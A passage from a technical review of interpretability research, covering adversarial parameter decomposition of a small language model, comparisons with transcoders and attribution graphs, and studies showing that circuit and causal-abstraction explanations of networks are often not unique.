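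Suppose *g* is 0 for both of the cancelling parts and their masks come out as 0.9 and 0.2. The first part then adds 2.7 and the second subtracts 0.6, so the score of "Rome" shifts by 2.1. Training has to correct this error, for example by raising *g* for both parts.

The randomness also prevents a decomposition from shifting part of the computation into the predictors. Suppose a mechanism works in a plane and needs two subcomponents. A decomposition could replace them with hundreds of narrow ones at different angles, and the predictors could switch on only the one that fits the current input. This would look simpler, because only one subcomponent would be active instead of two, but the predictors would be computing which angle to use. With random masks, many of the other subcomponents are partly on as well, so the output is too large and points in the wrong direction.

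SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones that APD struggled with.

### Adversarial masks

Random masks proved too weak a test for language models. Suppose a network has 100 pairs of cancelling parts, each contributing +3 and −3. With random masks, some pairs shift the score up and others shift it down, so the total shift is typically around 12. Keeping every +3 and removing every −3 shifts it by 300. Average performance under random masks can therefore look good even when some combinations ruin the output.

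Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary in their next method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The adversary is an optimisation procedure that adjusts the masks step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. The importance values limit these adjustments, so it can't change the mask on a subcomponent whose *g* is 1. Training also uses random masks, partly so that it doesn't focus on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones.

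VPD also adds a new penalty that encourages simplicity, because even a rank-one subcomponent can do two unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent does one job on 250 of 1,000 tokens and another job on a different 250. Splitting it in two doesn't reduce the total importance, which is 500 either way. For each subcomponent, the new penalty multiplies the number of uses by the logarithm of one plus that number. The total is 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,484, for the combined subcomponent and 2 × 250 × log₂ 251, or about 3,986, for two separate ones, so splitting lowers the penalty.

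The remaining term in the training objective keeps the subcomponents close to the original weights. VPD puts any difference into a leftover component for each matrix and always treats that component as removable.

### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They split 24 of its weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available in training, 9,972 were *alive* at the end, meaning that their average importance was more than negligible. The model uses an average of 205 of these (2.1 per cent) at each token position.

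A subcomponent can be active without being important. For example, one subcomponent responds to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 19.1 on the verb "like" and 12.7 on the verb "do", and its importance is 1 on both. On the second "like", which isn't a verb, its activation is 2.9 but its importance is 0.

The table shows how well the network predicts the next token with different masks. The last column gives the share of the original network's training compute needed to reach the same loss. For example, 26.9 per cent means that the masked network predicts no better than the original did after 26.9 per cent of its training compute.

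| Weights in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftovers | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between *g* and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with *g* above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The small gap between the losses can represent a lot of compute, because a network makes most of its progress early in training. Removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so they contribute something as a group. The result still compares well with the one other method for which Bushnaq and colleagues found this figure, an SAE with 16 million entries that recovered 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute and replaced only one layer. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in how efficiently they used their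 training compute.

The adversarial results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities moved from the original ones, with 0 meaning identical. After 20 steps of the adversary's search it was 0.83, and the network's text still made some sense. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents makes the network worse than random guessing. VPD's decomposition is more causally faithful than one trained without an adversary, but it is not fully faithful.

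The method found parts that researchers would miss if they took attention heads as units. Most subcomponents in the attention layers spread over several heads. One pair in the second layer seems to make several heads attend to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues removed different subcomponents from the query matrix, which helps determine which tokens each token attends to. Attention to recent tokens fell greatly only when they removed one member of this pair.

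### Six parts or 150

For individual predictions, the results depend heavily on the test. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction, first by removing all the others.

This left only six subcomponents, in two pathways. One pathway carries information about "princess" to the position of "lost", where the model makes its prediction. The other detects the verb "lost" and raises the scores of words such as "her". The six subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.895 and also work for "The lady lost her crown". An analyst could easily mistake this for a complete explanation.

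But the six subcomponents predict "her" more confidently than the full network does, which suggests that something is missing. When an adversary could restore any of the removed subcomponents at any strength, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to promote "her", but not to hold back pathways that promote other words. Repeating the search with an adversary left 150 subcomponents, which kept the probability at 0.443 under adversarial masks, though even this larger set does not quite capture the whole computation.

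The two pathways have a causal role. Removing one subcomponent of the first pathway from the full network changes the network's top prediction to "his". Another subcomponent in the same pathway is harder to name, because it fires on female names and in various other contexts, apparently including scientific ones.

In another example, the model has to close an angle bracket. The simple test again gave a small set (14 subcomponents), while the adversarial test gave 158. The larger set includes several that carry information through the second layer's attention. Removing these from the full network reduced the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. But when Bushnaq and colleagues ran only the larger set without these subcomponents, the probability stayed at about 1. The simple test would therefore have classed them as unnecessary, although the network's prediction depends on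 them.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem affects much existing work on finding circuits, because that work mostly removes the remaining parts without an adversary. If so, many published circuits are sufficient for a behaviour but leave out much of what the network does to produce it.

### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent does what its description suggests, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues picked one that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on the same character elsewhere. They left the direction it reads unchanged and redirected its output towards the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

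The researchers compared this manual edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on the text around emoticons, but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer in both places, so it is the better tool when there is enough data. The manual edit is still stronger evidence that the subcomponent does causal work than a readable description would be, because the researchers predicted the edit's effect from the subcomponent's role. However, they chose this example because the model had a few subcomponents that seemed to deal only with emoticons.

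### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative to decomposing the weights is to train a *transcoder*, which learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active entries from a large dictionary. An SAE reconstructs one set of activations, whereas a transcoder models the step from one set to the next. A *per-layer* transcoder approximates one block, while an entry in a *cross-layer* transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several.

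Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of their model's MLP blocks at once, either with transcoders or with the subcomponents that VPD selected. VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three different ways of counting them. But the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because it was trained on the network's final output, while the transcoders were trained, as is usual, to match the activations at each layer.

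VPD's advantage disappeared when the transcoders also trained on the final output, but the transcoders then had a different weakness. During training, a transcoder can receive either the original network's activations or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much the loss rose when transcoders were tested on the kind of input they were trained on and on the other kind. The figures for matching inputs are the best that the per-layer transcoders achieved.

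| Method | Same inputs as in training | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

If the transcoders had learned what each block does, they should have performed about equally well in both tests. Instead, they had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors. This is a good reason not to judge a decomposition only by how well it reproduces the output. The result is weaker evidence about transcoders trained in the usual way, which don't have the same opportunity to compensate.

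VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the usual number of available subcomponents, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 remained in use. With transcoders, almost every additional entry was used. VPD's result fits the argument about random masks, because narrow subcomponents would interfere with one another whenever they were partly on.

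They also checked what share of parts in a smaller decomposition resembled more than one part in a larger one, and found 57.0 per cent for per-layer transcoders and 2.7 per cent for VPD. The VPD figure is less informative than it looks, because subcomponents from different VPD runs generally have low similarity, so many may not resemble even one. The stable number of subcomponents is better evidence against splitting, although it doesn't show that each run finds the same ones.

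### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic replace a model's MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders to create a *replacement model*. They then build an *attribution graph* that shows which entries influence which others on a particular prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used this approach to study the "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model than any decomposed with VPD.

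Bushnaq and colleagues draw similar graphs between subcomponents. To find the strength of a link, they calculate how sensitive the later subcomponent is to the earlier one, leaving out effects that pass through other subcomponents, and multiply this by the earlier subcomponent's activation and importance. If the sensitivity is 0.5, the activation is 4 and the importance is 1, the link has a strength of 2.

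Such a graph shows how information flows on one prompt, but its estimate of how much a part matters can be wrong. For example, if an attention head already places nearly all its attention on one token, slightly changing the activation that drew its attention there makes almost no difference, so the link looks weak. But removing that activation completely could shift the head's attention elsewhere.

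A graph built on a replacement model describes the replacement, whose transcoder layers are much wider than the blocks they replace and can perform computations that the original network could not. The graph becomes evidence about the original only if interventions on the original have the effects it predicts. Lindsey and colleagues did manipulate the "Texas" step, which supports that part of their account.

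VPD avoids this gap because any combination of its subcomponents is a possible set of weights for the original network. However, its graphs aren't a full explanation either. They show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

### Training networks with few weights

Researchers can train a network that is easier to take apart, instead of decomposing an ordinary one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero, which leaves each part connected to only a few others.

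The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted text about equally well. Removing each circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks. But these experiments removed whole groups of parts together, so they don't rule out parts outside the circuit whose effects cancel each other. Sparse connections probably leave fewer opportunities for such cancellation, although only a test of many combinations could confirm this.

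*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in these networks can be explained one at a time. This is not true of dense networks, where the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each. A single weight may therefore be a reasonable unit in a sparse network but a poor one in a dense network, even when both learn from similar text.

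The main drawback is that these results describe networks trained to be sparse, so a company can't assume that an existing model works the same way. The OpenAI researchers propose *bridges*, linear maps that convert activations between a dense model and a sparse one. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mixture of layers from both models can still predict text well. This would tie the sparse model's activations more closely to the dense model's. But two layers can produce equivalent results by different methods, so a working bridge wouldn't show that the dense layer contains the same circuit.

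### How strict the test should be

An adversary with no limits would reject decompositions that seem correct. Suppose a network has 1,000 circuits that it isn't using on some input, and each adds noise of either +0.01 or −0.01. The noise mostly cancels, typically leaving a total of about 0.3 in either direction. But the adversary could remove all the negative contributions and leave a total of around 5. The network would then seem to need all 1,000 circuits, although it works well despite their noise.

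Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition, so that it has to find faults that affect many texts rather than exploit the noise in one. They suggest choosing the level of robustness according to what someone might want to do with the model. For example, a developer might remove the subcomponents that hold its knowledge of biology and expect no change on other subjects. The set of subcomponents removed is unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text by chance.

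This is sensible for editing, but it makes the list of parts depend on which removals the analyst cares about. There is also no agreed threshold, so it is unclear whether a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps counts as a pass. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, and describe their adversary as relatively primitive. A better adversary could make the training stricter, but it might also expose new faults in the existing decomposition.

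What counts as one part is a similar choice. Some mechanisms need several rank-one subcomponents. A mechanism that works in a plane, for example, needs two. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group subcomponents that tend to be important together, but they group them only after training, which already requires each subcomponent to be removable separately. That requirement is stricter than necessary if the real unit is the group. They rarely used the groups because most subcomponents were readable without them, so treating each subcomponent as one part is partly a matter of convenience.

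Description length is also a limited measure of simplicity. It takes about 13 bits to identify one of 10,000 subcomponents, so listing the 205 in use at one position takes about 2,700 bits, not counting the bits needed to describe their contents. But a short list of weights can produce a complicated computation once the network's nonlinear functions act on it. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they are minimising a stand-in for the quantity they care about, and that nobody has a good general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

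### Scale and ground truth

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is about half the size of GPT-2 Small, and they suggest that closing brackets is one of relatively few tasks simple enough for it to do well. The published dimensions of the network that predicts causal importance imply around 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model itself. The adversarial masks limit how much of the computation this predictor can take over, so its size doesn't make the decomposition wrong. But the compute it needs makes it uncertain whether the method can scale to models that solve problems like choosing a route.

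All of this also assumes that a network uses different parts for different inputs. The small share of subcomponents in use, 2.1 per cent, only weakly supports this, because the training objective rewards a small share. Some parts don't fit the pattern at all. The two subcomponents behind attention to the previous token are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens, so they are part of the explanation of almost every output and do little to distinguish one output from another.

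Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet all their criteria "strong candidates" for a network's ground-truth mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Researchers can compare components with known mechanisms in a toy network, but in a language model they can only check how the network behaves when they remove or change parts. More than one decomposition might pass that check.

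## Whether one decomposition is the right one

Someone who explains a decision by its primitives claims that the network uses these parts and not others. If many incompatible lists of parts pass every test, the tests give no reason to prefer one, and the claim seems empty. This argument assumes that the lists are in fact incompatible, that more than one of them passes every test, and that a claim is empty unless the tests single it out.

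Lists of primitives at different levels of detail don't compete, since a model can go to the nearest unvisited city by performing lookups and comparisons. But a model that found its route by going to the nearest city did not find it by comparing all 60 round trips. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The paper asks whether the field's usual tests make an explanation identifiable, a term it borrows from statistics.

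### One tiny network, many explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Researchers searched a neural network that computes XOR in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they looked for every subnetwork that still gave the right answers with everything else removed, then for logic gates that fitted its neurons. They found 85 perfect circuits, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a logical formula for XOR and swapped activations between inputs to find neurons that behaved like the formula's intermediate steps. They tried only two formulas and found 159 ways to place them in the network,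 including perfect placements for both.

A second XOR network shows where the readings come from. One of its 59 perfect circuits uses two neurons in the first hidden layer, P and Q, and two in the second, R and S. To read a neuron as a logic gate, an analyst picks a boundary and counts activations above it as 1 and below it as 0. The boundaries Méloux and colleagues list for this circuit imply the following ranges.

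| Inputs | P | Q | R | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | 0.151 to 0.397 | 0.777 to 0.987 | below 0.5 |
| One 0, one 1 | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | below 0.151 | above 0.987 | above 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | above 0.397 | below 0.777 | below 0.5 |

If the analyst puts R's boundary at 0.151, R is 1 whenever the two inputs are equal. The output neuron then appears to reverse R, and S plays no part in the answer. If the analyst instead puts S's boundary at 0.987, S is 1 only when the inputs differ. S then computes XOR and the output neuron copies it, so R plays no part. Both readings fit every input, as do 22 others.

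Some of this abundance comes from forcing each neuron to carry a single bit. All four hidden neurons have three levels of activity, one for each row of the table, and each reading ignores some of these differences. The two readings also predict different results for an experiment. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and the analyst gives R the activation it has for 1 and 1 while leaving S alone. The output should change if it depends only on R, and stay the same if it depends only on S. The circuit-first search doesn't run this experiment, since it only checks that the gates fit the activations. The algorithm-first search does use interventions, which ruled out all but 4 of 56 possible formulas for this network.

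The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. Networks trained on a single easy task may be an unusually bad case because they have spare capacity.

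The test for circuits was also lenient, because each circuit only had to work with all the other parts removed at once, not with every combination of them removed. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should give a causal justification for what it leaves out. Their results show that the usual tests don't single out one explanation, but leave open whether stricter tests would.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

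Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the model should write "D".

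They drew the words from four groups based on how often each word occurs in Pythia's training text, and added a mixed group as a control. For each group and model, they extracted three circuits, each from a fresh sample of words, for a total of 75 circuits. Their search program removed connections between components one by one, as long as each removal barely changed the output.

The circuits showed some signs of specialisation. Those for rarer words were larger in every model except the smallest, and circuits from the same group overlapped slightly more than circuits from different groups. In the largest model, two circuits from the same group shared 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 per cent for two from different groups. Most of the variation between circuits therefore appeared even when the researchers repeated the search with the same kind of words.

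The structural differences had little effect on function. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that connections that seemed specific to one group helped 81 to 97 per cent as much on the other groups as on their own. Together, the connections found in at least three of the five groups recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. When the researchers replaced a model's activations on one group of words with its activations on another, the output followed the replacement at least 94 per cent of the time in the four larger models.

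A core defined as the connections found in all five groups recovered 71 per cent of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. The search apparently keeps different interchangeable connections in different runs, so requiring a connection to appear every time excludes too much.

A common way of testing circuits would have made the strict core look nearly complete. If a component contributes at least one connection to the circuit, this test keeps all of that component's outgoing connections, including those that the search removed. In the largest model, this raised the strict core's accuracy from about 12 to about 97 per cent.

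As a positive control, to check that these methods could detect a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers damaged recall but not copying. In these six, the same pipeline found different circuits for the two rules. They shared only 21 per cent of their connections, compared with 79 per cent for repeated extractions of the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

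This is good evidence that the 75 circuits are mostly variants of one mechanism per model, so the second assumption of the argument is weaker here than in the XOR networks. A partial replication on subject–verb agreement also found circuits that differed in structure but worked across groups. However, the study compared only the connections between whole components, so it did not look for differences at particular token positions or in the features inside a component. It also can't fully explain why the circuits vary, because the results would be much the same whether a model had redundant routes or one route that the search could prune in several ways.

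A single extracted circuit is a poor list of primitives. Many of its connections are there because the search happened to keep them. Connections that recur across repeated searches are better candidates.

### What an experiment can settle

A different problem arises when several networks behave identically. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update the same hidden units at each step. Each network had six hidden units and had to report whether it had read an odd number of 1s so far. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy.

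To find the units that carry this information, the researchers had each network read two different beginnings, such as 011, which has an even number of 1s, and 010, which has an odd number. They then replaced some of the hidden units' values from the first beginning with those from the second and let the network read on. If the chosen units carry the information, the network should continue as though it had read 010. The smallest set that achieved this more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

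Perfect performance on a task doesn't determine how many parts a network uses for it, just as networks that perform modular addition perfectly can do it in different ways. Each network may still have one correct decomposition, but an analyst can't assume that one network's decomposition applies to another.

He and colleagues also give a general limit on what experiments can establish. Take the claim that at most three units carry the information. The claim is false for some possible mechanisms, and one of these would produce results most like those of the real network. The *information distance* measures how well an average trial separates the real mechanism from that closest rival, given the best choice of experiments:

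*D*\* = max over *w* of inf over θ′ of Σ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ(θ) ‖ *P*ₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the real mechanism, and θ′ ranges over all mechanisms that make the claim false. *P*ₐ gives the probability of each possible result of experiment *a*, *w*ₐ is the share of trials spent on that experiment, and KL is the measure of difference between probability distributions that Bushnaq and colleagues used.

If *D*\* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. If it is positive, establishing the claim with an error probability of α takes at least log(1/α)/*D*\* trials on average. For an α of 5 per cent, log(1/α) is about 3, so a *D*\* of 0.01 requires an average of at least about 300 trials.

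He and colleagues built two systems for which the distance is zero. One is a network with feedback among four noisy units, and the other is a chain in which information flows only forwards. At a particular delay, any given input produces the same output probabilities in both systems, so an analyst who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot tell them apart. Recording one internal unit as well distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Whether two explanations can be distinguished can therefore depend on which experiments the analyst runs.

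Whether many decompositions pass "every test" therefore depends on which experiments count. Some claims about parts also have a unique answer. He and colleagues ran a similar experiment on six versions of GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as one that should end with "Mary" because John is the person giving. In each of five versions that differed only in their random seed, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of attention heads carried the answer more than 90 per cent of the time, and no single head did. OpenAI's original version needed three heads.

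The number of heads needed depends on the threshold. At 95 per cent, some of the five versions needed three heads instead of two. Claims near a threshold also take more trials to check, because halving the gap between a set's success rate and the threshold requires about four times as many. Researchers usually estimate success rates on a fixed batch of prompts and judge the claim from that estimate. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure led them to accept it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts.

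One example is enough to prove that some set of heads is sufficient, but proving that no smaller set would do requires ruling out every smaller set. He and colleagues did both for some models with billions of parameters. In one family of models that recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, the version with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three. These results locate the information only to the level of whole heads and don't explain what the heads compute.

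### Matching an algorithm to a network

To find out what a network computes, researchers often propose an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. *Causal abstraction* is the standard framework for this. The analyst matches each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations, makes corresponding changes to both, and checks whether the outputs still agree.

For example, suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm first stores whether the left pair matches in a variable. Given A, A, B, C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the algorithm answers no. If the analyst replaces the variable's value with its value from an input whose left pair doesn't match, the algorithm treats neither pair as matching and answers yes. If the network uses this algorithm, it should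 also switch to yes when the analyst makes the corresponding swap in its activations. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Usually no single neuron holds such a variable, so the analyst rewrites the activations in new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and converts the result back. The change of coordinates is called an *alignment map*. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because they assume that networks represent features as directions. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

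*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to almost any network that solves it. Two of the proof's assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some activation in each layer leads to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore work out which inputs were used in a swap of activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then acts as a lookup table for the algorithm's answers, and the network only outputs them.

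The remaining assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and the network must have enough neurons to arrange in the same order as the algorithm's steps. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and an analyst might be unable to find it from limited data.

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained such maps. On the task with four items, linear maps matched the algorithm much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network holds the variable. Flexible non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, so their results did not indicate a location.

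### Running the method on an untrained network

They also tried the method on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so if a method finds an algorithm in them, it isn't measuring what training produced. The task was again to finish a sentence with the right name, such as "Juana" after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names.

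With a non-linear map, the untrained models matched this algorithm on 100 per cent of swaps. Fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task, scored lower than their untrained versions but still matched it well. An untrained network can match the algorithm because its random weights preserve the information in the input, which the map can then use.

Linear maps gave more sensible results. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may itself learn some of the task.

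An untrained network is a useful control for any method meant to find primitives, including SAEs. If a method scores as well on random weights as on trained ones, its score isn't evidence that it found learned parts. A much higher score on the trained network is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the decomposition is unique, because several different decompositions could pass the same test.

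Testing on new kinds of input is another useful check. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that weren't in their training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names. Sutter and colleagues think this kind of generalisation should be central to such analyses, although their theorem doesn't establish how much is enough.

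### Accepting, restricting or ignoring the alternatives

The argument's last assumption, that a claim is uninformative unless the tests rule out every alternative, is too strong. The tests left four formulas for the second XOR network, but they ruled out 52 others, so the results are still informative about the network. That leaves open what a researcher can claim about the remaining four.

One option is to treat all the decompositions as equivalent, like coordinate systems. A map can measure longitude from Greenwich or from Paris, and neither choice is more correct. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. On this view, the real findings are what all the descriptions share, such as the distance between two cities or the plane that contains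 a circle of features.

This means giving up the claim that the individual parts are special, and it requires a reason to call the descriptions equivalent. With longitude, a simple rule converts one system into the other. The justification is weaker for the 75 Pythia circuits, which perform similarly in a range of tests. There is no justification for the two readings of the XOR circuit, because the output depends on R in one and on S in the other. Treating them as equivalent would ignore a difference that an experiment could settle.

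Researchers can also restrict which decompositions they allow. Allowing only linear alignment maps rules out the construction in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, and the uniqueness theorem for features also depends on a restriction, that features combine as sparse sums of directions. But the result is then reliable only if the restriction fits the network. An analyst who allows only linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores in another way.

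Researchers disagree about how serious this risk is. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody then knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. But researchers had mostly looked with linear tools, so this is weak evidence that language models have only linear representations. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features. Otherwise, the analyst has to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and no principle determines the right balance. Preferring the smallest circuit has a similar weakness, because needing one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

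The most modest option is to require only that a decomposition correctly predict the effects of interventions. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over one method for finding variables. Critics objected that the method may activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and its defenders replied in part that its explanations still allow people to predict and control the network. That may be enough for someone who wants to edit a model.

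But choosing this option means giving up the claim that the network itself uses these parts and not others. The explanation also holds only relative to a set of interventions. Two decompositions may predict the same result for every swap an analyst has tried and different results for the next one, so the analyst has to state which interventions the predictions cover. A decomposition that predicts only the effects of swapping names in one kind of sentence gives no reason to expect the same parts to do the same job in another task.

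## Whether the same part does the same job in different tasks

A part that works for only one kind of sentence is closer to an entry in a lookup table than to a primitive. Suppose an attention head matters both when a model plans a route and when it chooses between three flats. The head might perform the same operation in both tasks, such as picking the smaller of two numbers. It might do something every task requires, such as marking where the text begins, which would explain neither choice. Or it might do two unrelated jobs. Removing the head would harm both tasks in all three cases, so an analyst also has to examine what the head does and test it on other tasks.

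| What the overlap means | Tasks harmed by removing the part | What the part does |
|---|---|---|
| Shared algorithm | Those that need its operation, but not others | The same operation in each of those tasks |
| General requirement | Nearly all | Something that has little to do with any particular task |
| Different jobs | Both | Something different in each task |

### Why networks might share parts

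A single routine for comparing numbers uses fewer of a network's limited parameters than separate routines for every task that involves a comparison. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory of learning on such discrete units, called *quanta*. A quantum is an indivisible module that, for example, retrieves a fact or carries out an algorithm, and a network either has it or lacks it.

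They wanted to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. They assume that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the *k*th quantum is useful for a share of predictions

*p*ₖ ∝ 1/*k*ᵅ⁺¹

If α is 1, the second quantum is a quarter as common as the first, and the third is a ninth as common. Suppose also that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions from *b* to *a*. A network with the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

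*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*) Σ *p*ₖ ≈ *a* + *C*/*n*ᵅ

where the sum covers the quanta after the *n*th, and *C* is a constant. With an α of 1, ten times as many quanta leave a tenth of the avoidable loss. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the size of the network, so the avoidable loss falls as a power of size with exponent α. Adding data helps more slowly, with exponent α/(α + 1), because a network has to see enough examples of each quantum and the later ones are rare.

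Michaud and colleagues first tested this on 500 artificial puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Each puzzle asked whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd number of 1s. Networks learned each puzzle fairly abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, so the theory holds only if most predictions use several quanta. Michaud and colleagues also looked for the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted correctly and grouped them by gradient, meaning how each prediction would change the model's weights. They assumed that predictions with similar gradients use the same module. One group consisted of continuations of numbered sequences. The sizes of the groups fell with their rank at a slope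 of −1.24, and the theory predicted −1.08. This is not a strict test, because Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, which allows any α from about 0.04 to 0.44. Across that range, ten times as many parameters would cut the avoidable loss by between 9 and 64 per cent.

Later work has found some support for the theory and several problems with it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually learn internal features before they suddenly master a task, so the sudden improvement may not mark when the network acquires a part. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the groups researchers discover often don't match any skill a person would recognise.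 Michaud and colleagues themselves consider it risky to assume that everything a model learns is discrete, and say that a smooth process might explain the scaling more simply.

They also treated quanta as independent, although some are presumably easier to learn once others are in place. A network that has to compute *x*⁸, for example, could learn to square a number and then do so three times. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, use this example and derive an approximate rule for how long a network takes to acquire a quantum:

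time ∝ κ/*p*

Here *p* is the share of examples that need the quantum, and κ measures how hard that quantum is to learn given what the network already has.

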